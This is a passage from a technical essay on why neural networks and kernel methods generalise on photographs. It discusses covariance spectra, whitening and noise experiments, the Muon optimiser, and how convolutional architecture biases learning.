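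The same is true of kernel methods based on lengths and inner products, and for them the result holds exactly in every run. Scrambling the images destroys their smoothness but does not change the matrix K of similarities between training images, so the smallest possible squared norm of a function that fits the labels, yᵀK⁻¹y, also stays the same.

Whitening, by contrast, changes the inner products. Smoothness helps a fully connected network only through its effect on the covariance spectrum and on how the labels relate to that spectrum. The network would do equally well on any images with the same inner products and labels, however rough they looked.

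None of this applies directly to a convolutional network, whose small filters link neighbouring pixels and whose performance does depend on how the pixels are arranged. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' three-layer fully connected network was far less accurate than their convolutional one, so image smoothness may also help in a way that this explanation leaves out.

### The argument restated

Batterman and Woodward's four steps need two changes. They have to refer to variances in the space of images instead of distances within a picture, and they need a premise about labels. For a fully connected network or a kernel method, the argument then becomes:

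1. Photographs are smooth, and their statistics are roughly the same across the picture. Most of their variance therefore lies along a small number of directions in the space of images.
2. Among the functions that fit the training data, training selects one with a low norm.
3. To produce outputs that vary by a given amount, a function needs a smaller norm if it relies on directions of high variance.
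4. The correct labels depend mostly on those directions.
5. The selected function therefore tends to generalise.

Step 2 holds exactly for linear models and kernel methods that start from zero, but is much less certain for networks that learn features. Step 3 follows from the formulas above. Step 4 is the new premise, and the smoothness of images does not guarantee it.

Batterman and Woodward expected networks to do worse on data without the smoothness of photographs. The restated argument instead predicts that scrambled photographs should be no harder for a fully connected network than the originals. The hard datasets should be those whose variance is spread evenly over many directions, or whose labels depend on the directions of low variance.

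## What happens to learning when the smoothness is removed?

If the restated argument is right, flattening the covariance spectrum of photographs should make a fully connected network or a kernel method generalise worse. In experiments, complete flattening does have this effect. Mild flattening often improves accuracy, however, which suggests that the natural spectrum favours broad patterns too strongly.

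### Whitening the images

ZCA whitening, the usual way to whiten images, divides an image's component along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction, then converts the result back into pixels. Whitened CIFAR-10 photographs still show shapes and colours, but their neighbouring pixels are no longer correlated.

Wadia and colleagues drew subsets of many sizes from CIFAR-10 and made three copies of each. They left one copy unchanged, whitened the second with a transformation calculated from the training images alone, and whitened the third with one calculated from the training and test images together. They then trained the same kind of model on each copy.

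Linear models and fully connected networks did no better than guessing when the training and test images were whitened together and there were fewer images than dimensions. For example, whitening the two-pixel images (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. The same happens to every pair of images, however similar, whenever there are no more images than dimensions and no image is a weighted sum of the others. The test image's inner products with the training images are then all zero. The model can generalise only through these inner products, so it learns nothing that applies to the test image.

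The fully connected networks for CIFAR-10 had 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 2,000 units, and their accuracy stayed at chance until the subset had more than 3,072 images. On MNIST, similar networks began to recover at 276 images instead of 784, the number of pixels, because many pixels near the edge are almost always blank and the digits vary in only about 276 dimensions. The match with the predicted threshold is strong evidence for the explanation, although the test sets were tiny at the smallest sizes. With ten images in total, only two were for testing, though Wadia and colleagues averaged over 20 repetitions.

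In practice, people calculate the whitening transformation from the training images alone. The training images are then at right angles to one another, but a test image still has some overlap with each of them, so the network can generalise a little by interpolating between them. It did worse than on the original images at every training set size. On CIFAR-10, whitening reduced the fully connected networks' performance by about 20 per cent even with the largest training set, which had more than ten times as many examples as dimensions.

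Wadia and colleagues also trained a wide residual network, a large convolutional network, on between 10 and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Its first layer is not fully connected, so their theorem does not cover it. Whitening the images with a transformation computed from the training set still reduced its accuracy, even when there were more training images than input dimensions. Its accuracy began to recover at smaller training set sizes than the theory gives for fully connected networks. They ran only two random seeds for each size and did not try whitening training and test images together.

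Wadia and colleagues found that linear models trained on whitened data still did worse than those trained on unwhitened data when the whitening transformation was calculated from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, whatever the size of the training set. They tested this because a covariance matrix estimated from a few hundred images is inaccurate, which could have explained the worse results. Using all the images improved the results only slightly.

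### Noise that whitening lets in

When a linear model has more examples than dimensions, whitening can do damage only during training. Without whitening, the model learns directions of high variance γ faster, because of the factor 1 − e^(−γt). Whitening removes this difference in speed, and the difference is useful when the labels contain random errors.

Suppose these errors have variance σ² and there are n examples. After full training, the coefficient along a direction in which the inputs have variance γ is off by a random amount with variance σ²/(nγ). This amount is multiplied by the input's component along that direction, which has variance γ, so the γ cancels and every direction adds σ²/n to the test error, even if it is unrelated to the label. If training stops at time t, each direction adds only (1 − e^(−γt))² × σ²/n.

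The table gives the test error for data that vary along 1,024 directions, the i-th with variance 1/i, and a training set of 4,096 examples. Each label is the sum of a signal and a random error, both with variance 1. The test error excludes the random errors in the test labels, and the calculation assumes that the variances in the training set match those in the population.

| | Original spectrum | Whitened |
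|---|---|---|
| Label depends on the 1st component, training stops at the best time | 0.0015 | 0.20 |
| Label depends on the 1,000th component, training stops at the best time | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Training runs to the end, either label | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the model trained on the original images has nearly finished learning the useful component before it has fitted much noise from the weak ones. The model trained on whitened images fits the 1,023 useless components as fast as the useful one. In the second row, whitening helps because the useful component is so weak that the model trained on the original images fits nearly all the others first.

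Wadia and colleagues saw the same pattern in their linear experiments. Models trained on whitened data reached their lowest error sooner, but that error was higher than the lowest error of models trained on unwhitened data. With long enough training, both ended up with the same error.

Explaining the 20 per cent gap for fully connected networks takes a further step, because those networks trained until they labelled 99.9 per cent of the training images correctly. They have about ten million weights, so very many functions fit the training images. The order in which the networks learn the directions influences which of these functions they end up with.

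### Adding noise to the fine detail

Ghorbani and colleagues flattened the spectrum by strengthening the weak directions. They split each FMNIST training and test image into frequency components, added random noise to roughly the highest three quarters of the frequencies, then converted the image back and rescaled it to a standard length. The untouched low frequencies held over 95 per cent of the dataset's variance. The noise strength τ is the length of the noise divided by the length of the image.

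At τ = 3 the noise has nine times the energy of the image. It is spread over about 600 of the 784 frequencies, so each noisy direction has nearly three times the variance of the average direction without noise. Almost all the information in the broad pattern is still there, but a learner can no longer find it by looking for the directions with the most variance.

On clean FMNIST images, two-layer networks of 4,096 units and several kernel methods based on the same architecture had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernel methods lost accuracy rapidly and the networks much more slowly. On a smaller task, distinguishing aeroplanes from cats in 10,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the trained network was more accurate than the corresponding kernel method by 0.6 percentage points without noise and by 4.5 points at noise level τ = 3.

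This fits their theory, in which a network can align its first-layer weights with the useful directions but a kernel method cannot. The noise also destroys any useful information in the high frequencies, so part of the drop in accuracy for both networks and kernel methods is unrelated to the spectrum.

Ghorbani and colleagues then did the reverse, leaving the high frequencies alone and replacing the lowest ones with random noise whose averages and covariances matched those of the real images. They compared fully connected networks on FMNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with their corresponding kernel methods. Again the kernel methods started out with accuracy comparable to the networks' but lost it much faster as more frequencies were replaced.

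This experiment tests the premise about labels. The new low frequencies vary as much as the old ones, so the covariance spectrum stays almost the same, but they no longer help predict the label. A kernel method still relies on them because their variance is high. The result agrees with the second row of the table above.

### Partial whitening

Complete whitening and the natural spectrum are two ends of a range. Partial whitening, also called regularised whitening, changes the variance γ of a direction into

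γ / (γ + ε × the average variance),

where ε sets the strength. At ε = 0 every direction gets the same variance, and at very large ε the spectrum keeps its original shape. The next table applies the formula to the same 1,024 directions as before, and shows each variance relative to the largest.

| Component | Original | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
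| 10th | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100th | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 1,000th | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 1 |

Partial whitening mainly evens out the strong components, while the weak ones still differ in strength. At ε = 1, the 1st and 10th components become almost equal, but the 100th is still nearly five times as strong as the 1,000th.

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Jaehoon Lee, Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) tried a range of whitening strengths on CIFAR-10. Complete whitening made both kernel methods and trained networks less accurate, as Wadia and colleagues had predicted. With a well-chosen ε, most of the models did better than on the original images. The table gives the models' test accuracies in per cent. The kernel methods describe infinitely wide versions of the networks, and pooling means averaging each filter's response over all positions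 in the picture.

| Architecture | Kernel, original images | Kernel, partly whitened | Network, original images | Network, partly whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.1 | 59.7 | 47.8 | 44.3 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 66.6 | 69.7 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 77.0 | 83.2 | 80.3 | 84.9 |

The gains are largest for convolutional models with pooling. The trained fully connected network got worse, and a variant with different weight scaling fell from 46.2 to 44.9 per cent accuracy. The natural spectrum seems to be more useful than the flattened one for fully connected networks.

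Pooling may explain part of the pattern. Averaging over positions already favours broad spatial patterns, and Jaehoon Lee and colleagues note that the spread between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a pooling network's kernel is about 1,024 times that of the other architectures, a factor equal to the number of pixels. On the original photographs, this adds to the bias from the images themselves, and partial whitening would then correct the combined excess. Lee and colleagues found that the best ε was 10 for the fully connected kernels and 1 for the convolutional ones, so the fully connected kernels needed less whitening.

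By 2023 the method was a standard step for convolutional kernels on images. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) lists ε = 3 for one such kernel and 0.1 for another, so the best strength evidently depends on the model.

The same trade-off in how much to whiten applies to the learned features inside a network. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening* (2020) compared ways of whitening the outputs of the hidden layers of a standard convolutional network. Whitening all the features in a layer together gave significantly worse results than whitening them in small groups, which leaves correlations between the groups.

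### Training methods that flatten the spectrum

Second-order optimisers can also remove a learner's preference for strong directions. These optimisers, such as Newton's method, divide each component of the gradient by the curvature of the error in that direction. For a linear model with squared error, the curvature along a principal direction equals the variance along it, so the division cancels the effect of variance and the model learns all directions at the same rate. Wadia and colleagues proved that Newton's method on the original images then makes the same predictions as gradient descent on whitened images, and their experiments with linear models matched the proof.

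They also trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the Gauss–Newton method, a close relative of Newton's method. Gauss–Newton reached its best result on held-out images in about a hundredth as many steps as gradient descent. Its training loss was lower than gradient descent's, but its test loss was higher.

An optimiser can also flatten partially. Wadia and colleagues mixed the two methods with a weight ρ, so that a direction of curvature μ is learned at a rate proportional to

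μ / ((1 − ρ)μ + ρ).

At ρ = 0 the mixture is the Gauss–Newton method, and every direction has a rate of 1. At ρ = 1 it is gradient descent, and each direction's rate is its curvature μ. At ρ = 0.5, directions with curvatures of 100 and 10 have rates of 1.98 and 1.82, while those with curvatures of 0.1 and 0.01 have rates of 0.18 and 0.02. Like partial whitening, the mixture nearly equalizes the rates of high-curvature directions but preserves the differences among low-curvature ones.

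On 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, the mixture with ρ of about 0.5 trained faster than gradient descent and had a lower test loss. Wadia and colleagues took this to mean that ignoring the differences among the strongest directions helped this model on this dataset. They tested only one small architecture, with five random seeds, so the best ρ may differ for other architectures, but the result agrees with the gains from partial whitening.

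### Muon

The question has become more practical with Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Developers have since used it to train large models such as DeepSeek-V4. The gradient for a layer's weights is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it would change the weights along each of a set of directions. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to about 1, so it changes the weights about equally along each of those directions.

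Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, analysed a linear model trained with a simplified Muon without momentum. In their example, three classes make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the data, which gives the three relevant directions variances of 0.625, 0.425 and 0.325. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent brings the coefficients for these directions to 95 per cent of their final values after about 480, 700 and 920 steps, so it learns the highest-variance direction first. Under the simplified Muon, all three coefficients grow at the same speed and reach their final values after 80, 71 and 62 steps. The lowest-variance direction finishes first because its final value is smallest. Both methods end at the same solution, so the difference matters only if training stops early. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions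 in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, found that directions finish in the same reversed order when a product of two matrices has to match a target matrix.

Learning the principal directions at equal speeds can help. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a fully connected network on coloured MNIST digits, where 99 per cent of the training images of each digit had that digit's usual colour. The strongest principal directions represent colour, and weaker ones represent the digit's shape. On test images with the opposite colours, Muon improved early in training, while two methods that normalise the gradient in other ways took much longer. In versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 where the common classes had 20 times as many images as the rare ones, Muon also did better on the rare classes and about equally well on the common ones.

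Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, showed that the advantage can reverse. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST images, each with one bright pixel added at a position that indicated the digit. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, and reached a higher best accuracy on images without the extra pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better. The brighter the pixel, the stronger it is as a feature, so a bias towards strong features protects the network from relying on a faint pixel but draws it towards a very bright one.

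Muon may keep more of the preference in practice than these results suggest, because networks train on small random batches of examples, which makes the gradient noisy. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) analysed this effect in *From Parallel to Sequential*. Without noise, Muon turns pushes of 0.1 and 0.2 both into 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sign of each push is often wrong, and the average results are about 0.08 and 0.16. The stronger push again has about twice the effect of the weaker one, so Muon behaves more like gradient descent.

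When DeiT-small, a transformer image classifier, was trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches gave weights with a lower effective rank, meaning that the weights were concentrated in fewer directions. Larger batches tended to lower the accuracy. This fits the theory but is only indirect evidence about photographs. The theory assumes whitened inputs, in which all directions have the same variance, and the order of learning that small batches restore depends on how strongly each direction is correlated with the output. The theory therefore does not show that small batches bring back the preference for high-variance directions in images.

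### Variance and smoothness in space

Whitening photographs both evens out the variances and removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Only the change in variances can explain whitening's effect on a fully connected network, because such a network learns equally well from scrambled images. Wadia and colleagues' experiments with linear models give direct evidence that whitening can do harm without changing spatial smoothness. The inputs were the 512 outputs of an untrained convolutional network for each photograph, which the model treated as a list with no spatial order. Whitening these outputs still raised the best achievable test error.

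Text and sound also have steep spectra. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the covariance eigenvalues of images, text and sound all span a very large range and are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. Text has no counterpart to brightness that changes gradually across a surface. So if a steep spectrum helps learning, it could help with text too, and Batterman and Woodward's explanation, which relies on the smoothness of objects, would cover only one way data acquire such a spectrum.

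The noise experiments also partly separate the two properties. High-frequency noise makes the pictures rougher and the spectrum flatter, so it cannot show which change matters. Replacing low frequencies with noise changes neither much. In CIFAR-10, where the strengths of different waves are nearly uncorrelated, the altered pictures have almost the same power spectrum as the originals and are therefore as smooth by Ruderman's measures. The kernel method still lost accuracy quickly, so smooth pictures with a steep spectrum are not enough for accurate classification when the broad patterns carry no information about the class.

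The results for convolutional models are harder to interpret. Their filters combine neighbouring pixels, so whitening may hurt them by removing local correlations, apart from any effect of the flatter spectrum. Either change could explain the wide residual network's losses under whitening and the gains of convolutional models under partial whitening.

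## What changes when the network is convolutional?

A fully connected network learns scrambled photographs as well as the originals, so it can use their smoothness only through the covariance spectrum. People usually prefer convolutional networks for photographs, and Zhang and colleagues' convolutional network was far more accurate than their fully connected one on CIFAR-10. A convolutional network's connections depend on which pixels are neighbours, so smoothness might also help it directly.

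### Three assumptions about pictures

A convolutional layer contains filters, which are small grids of weights, commonly 3 by 3 pixels. The layer multiplies the pixels in one patch of the picture by a filter's weights, adds up the products and applies an activation function. It then does the same at every other position. For example, a filter with weights (−1, 1) applied to the row of pixels (0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9) gives the sums 0, 0.4 and 0, which mark an edge in the middle. Rearranging the row as (0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5) changes the sums to −0.4, 0.4 and −0.4, which no longer mark a single edge.

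A convolutional network builds in three assumptions. The first, locality, is that useful patterns fit inside small patches. The second is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so the network uses one filter at every position (weight sharing). The third is that a pattern's exact position matters little, so pooling averages a filter's outputs over a region or keeps only the largest. Together these assumptions save many weights. A 3 by 3 filter for colour images has 27 weights and produces about a thousand outputs on a CIFAR-10 picture, while a fully connected layer with 1,024 outputs needs 1,024 × 3,072 weights, or about 3.1 million.

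The three properties that suit a task to a convolutional network do not require smooth images. Suppose the task is to decide whether a small cross is hidden somewhere in a field of static. Neighbouring pixels in static are unrelated, but the cross is local, looks the same everywhere, and counts equally in any position, so a convolutional network suits the task.

The scrambling argument for fully connected networks does not apply to convolutional ones. It requires a matching set of starting weights for each permutation of the pixels. To match a 3 by 3 filter after the pixels are scrambled, a layer would need nine weights scattered across the picture, in a different arrangement for each position, and a convolutional layer cannot have such weights.

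### One permutation for every image

*MLP-Mixer* (2021) compares a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, with Mixer, a classifier with no ordinary convolutional layers. Mixer cuts each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, applies the same fully connected map to every patch, and alternates layers that combine information between patches with layers that process each patch separately. Both networks trained on three versions of JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. One version kept the original images, one used local shuffling, which reordered the patches and rearranged the pixels inside every patch in the same way, and one applied a single random permutation to all the pixels.

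Local shuffling did not affect Mixer's performance, but it significantly reduced ResNet's. The global permutation reduced ResNet's performance by about 75 per cent and Mixer's by about 45 per cent.

Mixer's results follow from its connections. Its first layer is fully connected within a patch, and its mixing layers are fully connected across patches, so for each local shuffle there is a matching set of starting weights that cancels it out. But Mixer applies the same weights to every patch, so it too assumes a weak form of locality and weight sharing. A global permutation breaks that assumption by filling each patch with pixels from all over the image, and Mixer loses accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' fully connected network makes no such assumption, and would on average still classify about 53 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images correctly after a global permutation.

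The pattern also appears outside classification, in models that estimate how probable an image is. In *MixerFlow* (2023), fixed shuffles of CIFAR-10 and 32 by 32 pixel ImageNet images harmed convolutional models far more than a Mixer-based one.

These experiments show that convolutional networks need the original arrangement of pixels, but they do not isolate the effect of smoothness. A permutation makes neighbouring pixels unalike, but it also scatters every eye, wheel and edge. It would scatter the hidden cross too, although the cross's background was never smooth.

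### The norm of a linear convolutional network

For linear networks, researchers can work out exactly how convolution changes the preference for low norms. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks without activation functions, whose filters are as wide as the input and wrap around at its edges. Such a network can compute every linear function of the image and no others, as can a plain linear classifier or a deep linear fully connected network. The three differ only in how their weights are arranged.

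Start with one convolutional layer followed by one output. If you slide a filter along a wave, the result is the same wave, perhaps stronger, weaker or shifted. A convolution therefore multiplies each wave in the picture by a number of its own. The output layer multiplies each wave by another number and adds up the results. Let β_k be the classifier's Fourier coefficient for wave k, which measures how strongly the output depends on that wave. Its size is

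|β_k| = a_k × b_k,

where a_k and b_k are the sizes of the corresponding coefficients of the filter and the output layer.

The Fourier transform preserves sums of squares, so the network's total squared weight is the sum of a_k² + b_k² over all the waves. As with the two weights of a ReLU unit, the cheapest split makes a_k and b_k equal, which costs 2|β_k|. With L layers, each coefficient is a product of L numbers, and the cheapest split makes all of them |β_k|^(1/L). The least total squared weight that produces the classifier is then

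L × (|β₁|^(2/L) + |β₂|^(2/L) + |β₃|^(2/L) + …).

For a linear fully connected network with one output, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces β is L × ‖β‖^(2/L), where ‖β‖ is the ordinary ℓ2 norm. A fully connected layer can gather all the waves into a single unit, so only their combined size matters. A convolutional layer has to scale each wave separately, so each wave adds its own term to the sum.

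The table compares two classifiers with an ℓ2 norm of 1. One uses a single wave, and the other uses four waves of equal strength. The costs leave out the factor L.

| Layers L | Exponent 2/L | Cost of one wave | Cost of four equal waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain linear classifier) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.83 |

In a fully connected network of any depth, both classifiers would require the same weight norm. Convolution adds a preference for sparse classifiers, which depend on few waves, and depth strengthens that preference.

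Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent has this preference without any explicit penalty. They assumed that some linear function separates the two classes, that training drives the loss to zero, and that the direction of the weights converges. For two layers, the classifier then converges in direction to the one with the smallest sum of |β_k| among those that classify every training example with a fixed margin. For more layers, they proved only that it reaches a stationary point of the corresponding problem, where no small change gives an immediate improvement but a better solution may exist elsewhere. They noted that real filters are much narrower than the picture, and that they had not worked out the penalty for narrow filters or for several outputs.

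The sparsity preference explains why scrambling hurts. Suppose the classes in a set of 32 by 32 greyscale pictures differ by a single wave, and the right classifier has an ℓ2 norm of 1. The wave corresponds to two Fourier coefficients of size 0.71, which sum to about 1.4. After a random permutation of the pixels, the right classifier looks like static, with its strength spread over about a thousand coefficients. Its ℓ2 norm is still 1, but the sum of the coefficient sizes rises to about 28. The permutation doesn't change the task for gradient descent on a fully connected linear network, but a two-layer convolutional network now has to learn a function whose coefficient sum is about twenty times larger.

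A small sum of Fourier coefficients is also a kind of function smoothness. For any two images,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (|β₁| + |β₂| + …) × (the largest change in any one wave).

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses this relationship to show that gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network yields the classifier most resistant to disturbances that change each wave by no more than a fixed amount. If a disturbance changes each of 1,024 waves by 0.01, the image moves a straight-line distance of 0.32, and the output of a function with an ℓ2 norm of 1 could change by up to 0.32. If the absolute values of the function's Fourier coefficients sum to 1, its output can change by at most 0.01.

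### Dominant waves

The Fourier penalty weights all spatial frequencies equally, so it penalizes fine stripes as much as broad ones with the same coefficient. Any preference for broad patterns must therefore come from the images.

In the earlier linear model, with training input (1, 2) and target 5, gradient descent from zero reached the coefficients (1, 2). If the inputs 1 and 2 are the strengths of two waves in a picture, the least-weight fit of a two-layer convolutional network is (0, 2.5), because the network minimises the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and that sum is 2.5 instead of 3. The linear model uses both waves in proportion to their strength, while the convolutional network uses only the stronger one. In a photograph, the stronger wave is usually the broader one. If the broad waves were filtered out first, the network would use a fine one.

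Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, followed this selection during training. They broke the differences between the classes' average images into components, ordered from broad distinctions (such as animals versus vehicles) to finer ones. Both convolutional and fully connected linear networks learned these components one after another, in sudden steps, starting with the broadest. The first-layer weights of the fully connected network became mixtures of the components, while the convolutional filter kept only the strongest waves of each component.

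While the network's predictions are still poor, the square of the filter's coefficient for a wave grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the wave's strength in the component that the network is learning. If one wave is twice as strong as another and their coefficients start equal, the stronger wave's squared coefficient has grown a thousandfold by the time the weaker wave's has grown about 32-fold. Growth stops once the network predicts the component correctly, so the weaker wave never catches up. A wave whose coefficient grew large early also has a head start when the network learns the next component.

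Pinson and colleagues tested this on four CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats). The fully connected network had learned all the components after about 18,000 samples and then began to overfit. The convolutional network needed many more samples but did not overfit, which they tentatively attribute to its sparse filters. They also trained a deeper network with 8 by 8 filters, ReLU activations and pooling. It learned the same components in similar steps but reached a lower error than a linear network, so it must also have learned something that class averages do not capture.

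Although they describe their result as seemingly at odds with spectral bias, it concerns image frequency, while spectral bias concerns response frequency. A linear classifier's output never oscillates as the image changes, so the classifier can rely on very fine stripes and still vary slowly over the space of images.

Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, extended the penalty to linear networks with many channels and outputs. They used an explicit penalty on squared weights instead of the implicit preference of gradient descent, so they could cover both squared error and cross-entropy. They predicted from the theory that a convolutional network would be most sensitive to the spatial frequencies that are strongest in its training images, and that depth and weight decay would make the match closer. They measured sensitivity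 as the slope of the trained network's output in the direction of a wave at each frequency. Their experiments with ordinary nonlinear networks agreed with these predictions on CIFAR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 without its low frequencies, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

This is close to what Batterman and Woodward conjectured, because a preference for small weights does adapt a convolutional network to the statistics of its images. But the network adapts to whichever frequencies are strong, most commonly the low frequencies of smooth images. This adaptation doesn't guarantee the right labels, because the class may depend on a weak frequency.

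### Small shifts and distortions

Moving a photograph one pixel to the left hardly ever changes what it shows, so a good classifier should give nearly the same output before and after. Image smoothness helps here, even without convolution. When a picture with N pixels shifts by one pixel, each pixel takes the value of its neighbour. The squared distance that the picture moves in the space of all images is therefore N times the mean squared difference between neighbours, ignoring the edges. For a linear function with coefficients a,

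|f(shifted x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖a‖ × √(N × D(1)),

where D(1) is the mean squared difference between neighbours in that picture.

Suppose a 32 by 32 picture has a contrast variance of 1 and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, so that D(1) is 0.2. Shifting the picture by one pixel moves it a distance of about 14, whereas an unrelated picture with the same variance is about 45 away. If the picture were random static, the shift would also move it about 45. Premises 1 and 3 are therefore connected in one respect, because the smoothness of photographs keeps their shifted copies nearby in the space of images, and a low-norm function cannot give nearby images very different outputs.

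Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, proved a much stronger guarantee for kernels built like convolutional networks. Each layer maps patches to features and blurs the result, which acts as pooling. Let Φ(x) be the final list of features for an image x. As with any kernel, a function with a low kernel norm gives similar outputs for images with similar features.

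Now let x′ be a distorted copy of x, in which each point has moved by some small amount. Bietti and Mairal showed that

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ (C₁ × stretch + C₂ × shift) × ‖x‖,

where "shift" is the furthest that any point moves and "stretch" measures how much the movement varies from one point to the next. A plain translation has no stretch. The constant C₂ is inversely proportional to the width of the last blurring step, so doubling that width halves the bound on the effect of a translation. C₁ grows as the cube of the patch size for two-dimensional pictures, where the patch size is relative to the blurring in the layer before. Doubling the patches thus multiplies this part of the bound by eight, which favours many layers of small filters, as in modern networks.

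The theorem assumes that the image is slightly blurred before it reaches the first layer. Bietti and Mairal consider this natural because each sensor in a camera collects light from a small area, but it is still an assumption about image smoothness. If the first-layer patch size is fixed, less initial blur makes the patches larger relative to the blur, which weakens the bound. For an image that is rough at the scale of the first filters, the bound may guarantee very little.

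The guarantee also weakens as the norm grows. Bietti and Mairal bounded the kernel norm of a convolutional network by a product of the sizes of its layers' weights, if the activation functions are smooth. ReLU networks lie outside the kernel's set of functions, but Bietti and Mairal proved a similar stability result for them using the product of the spectral norms. Like the Lipschitz bounds on deep networks, this product can greatly overstate the real sensitivity. They acknowledge that the kernel norm of an ordinary convolutional network is hard to control during training. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) studies the same kind of stability for the kernels that describe very wide convolutional networks.

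### Locality saves more data than weight sharing

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, asked whether convolutional networks owe their success mainly to locality or to weight sharing. In their setting, one kernel, the teacher, generates random target functions, and another, the student, tries to learn them from examples. Each target is a sum of functions of small patches:

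f(x) = g₁(patch 1) + g₂(patch 2) + g₃(patch 3) + …

The g's are all the same function in the convolutional version but differ in the local version. The student's patches have s pixels and may be larger than the teacher's.

Using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, they found that the error after n examples falls as

n^(−α/s),

where α describes how smooth the target function is. The number of pixels in the whole input does not appear in the exponent. For a rough target with α = 1, a student with patches of 3 pixels needs 2³ = 8 times as many examples to halve its error. A student that looks at all 9 pixels of a short input at once needs 2⁹ = 512 times as many. On a picture with 1,024 pixels, the corresponding factor would be 2 to the power 1,024.

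Weight sharing does not change the exponent of the learning curve. A local student without it has to learn the same function separately at every position, so it needs more examples by a factor equal to the number of patches. This factor can be large, but it does not depend on the required error, whereas the saving from locality grows as the required error falls. If the student's patches are smaller than the teacher's, the student cannot represent the target function, however much data it has.

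Numerical experiments with a few hundred to a few thousand examples matched these predictions. Favero and colleagues also tried local kernels on CIFAR-10, and the error fell faster with smaller filters. Their theory does not account for large features in real objects being made of smaller ones, and they regard this hierarchy as the reason for having many layers.

The inputs in the theory and in the main experiments were uniformly random, with no correlation between neighbouring pixels. Convolution made learning easier only because the labels depended on one small patch at a time. It can therefore make learning vastly easier without image smoothness. Smoothness enters only through the exponent α, which reflects the smoothness of functions of a patch.

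### Is the match built in or learned?

Convolutional networks might suit photographs because of their design, or because training on photographs shapes their filters. There is evidence for both.

In the thesis *How Data Organization Shapes Neural Network Learning*, Pirovano tested how networks respond to artificial images with random phases and equal contrast. The images' power spectrum falls as 1/k^β, with β ranging from 0 (static) to 5 (very smooth). In VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the average activation fell as the images became smoother, most steeply at β near 2, the typical value for photographs. A single convolutional layer with random weights gave the same curve, but in a fully connected layer with random weights, the average activation stayed constant as smoothness changed.

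The curves may differ because a convolutional filter receives only a small patch, and the average length of a patch depends on how smooth the image is. The average output of many random ReLU units is proportional to the length of their input. A fully connected unit receives the whole image, and all the images had the same length. A 3 by 3 filter receives nine pixels. If the contrast has a variance of 1, nearly all patches of static have similar lengths, about 2.9 on average. In a very smooth image, the nine pixels are almost equal, so some patches are uniformly bright or dark and others are close to zero. Their average length is about 2.4, although the average squared length is the same as in static.

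The exponent at which the response changes fastest depends more on the number of dimensions in the signal than on anything specific to photographs. Pirovano repeated the experiment with random filters on one-dimensional signals and three-dimensional volumes, and the response changed fastest near exponents of 1 and 3, respectively. These are the exponents at which every octave holds the same variance. Pirovano could not derive why the response changes fastest there. "Sensitivity" in this experiment means how much the exponent affects average activation, not the ability to tell images apart.

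To test whether the spectrum matters for classification, Pirovano trained a small convolutional network on versions of CIFAR-10 with altered spectra. The original dataset had a spectral exponent of 2.66. Each version kept the phases of every image but raised its amplitudes to some power.

| Exponent of the power spectrum | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% |
| 2.1 | 73.9% |
| 2.66 (original) | 72.6% |
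| 4.0 | 61.0% |

The best exponent was close to the network's most sensitive point. Pirovano tried only one architecture and one dataset, so this match may be a coincidence, but the gain of 1.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance, given 30 training runs at each exponent. The gain from slightly rougher images also resembles the gain from partial whitening, which has a different explanation.

Training can also make a convolutional network's filters smooth. Feinman and Lake (2019), in *Learning a smooth kernel regularizer for convolutional neural networks*, observed that the first-layer filters of VGG16 have similar weights at neighbouring positions. Gradient descent makes this likely because each update to a first-layer filter is a weighted sum of patches from the training images. Most of the variation in those patches is gradual, so filters that start with small weights come to share their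 smoothness.

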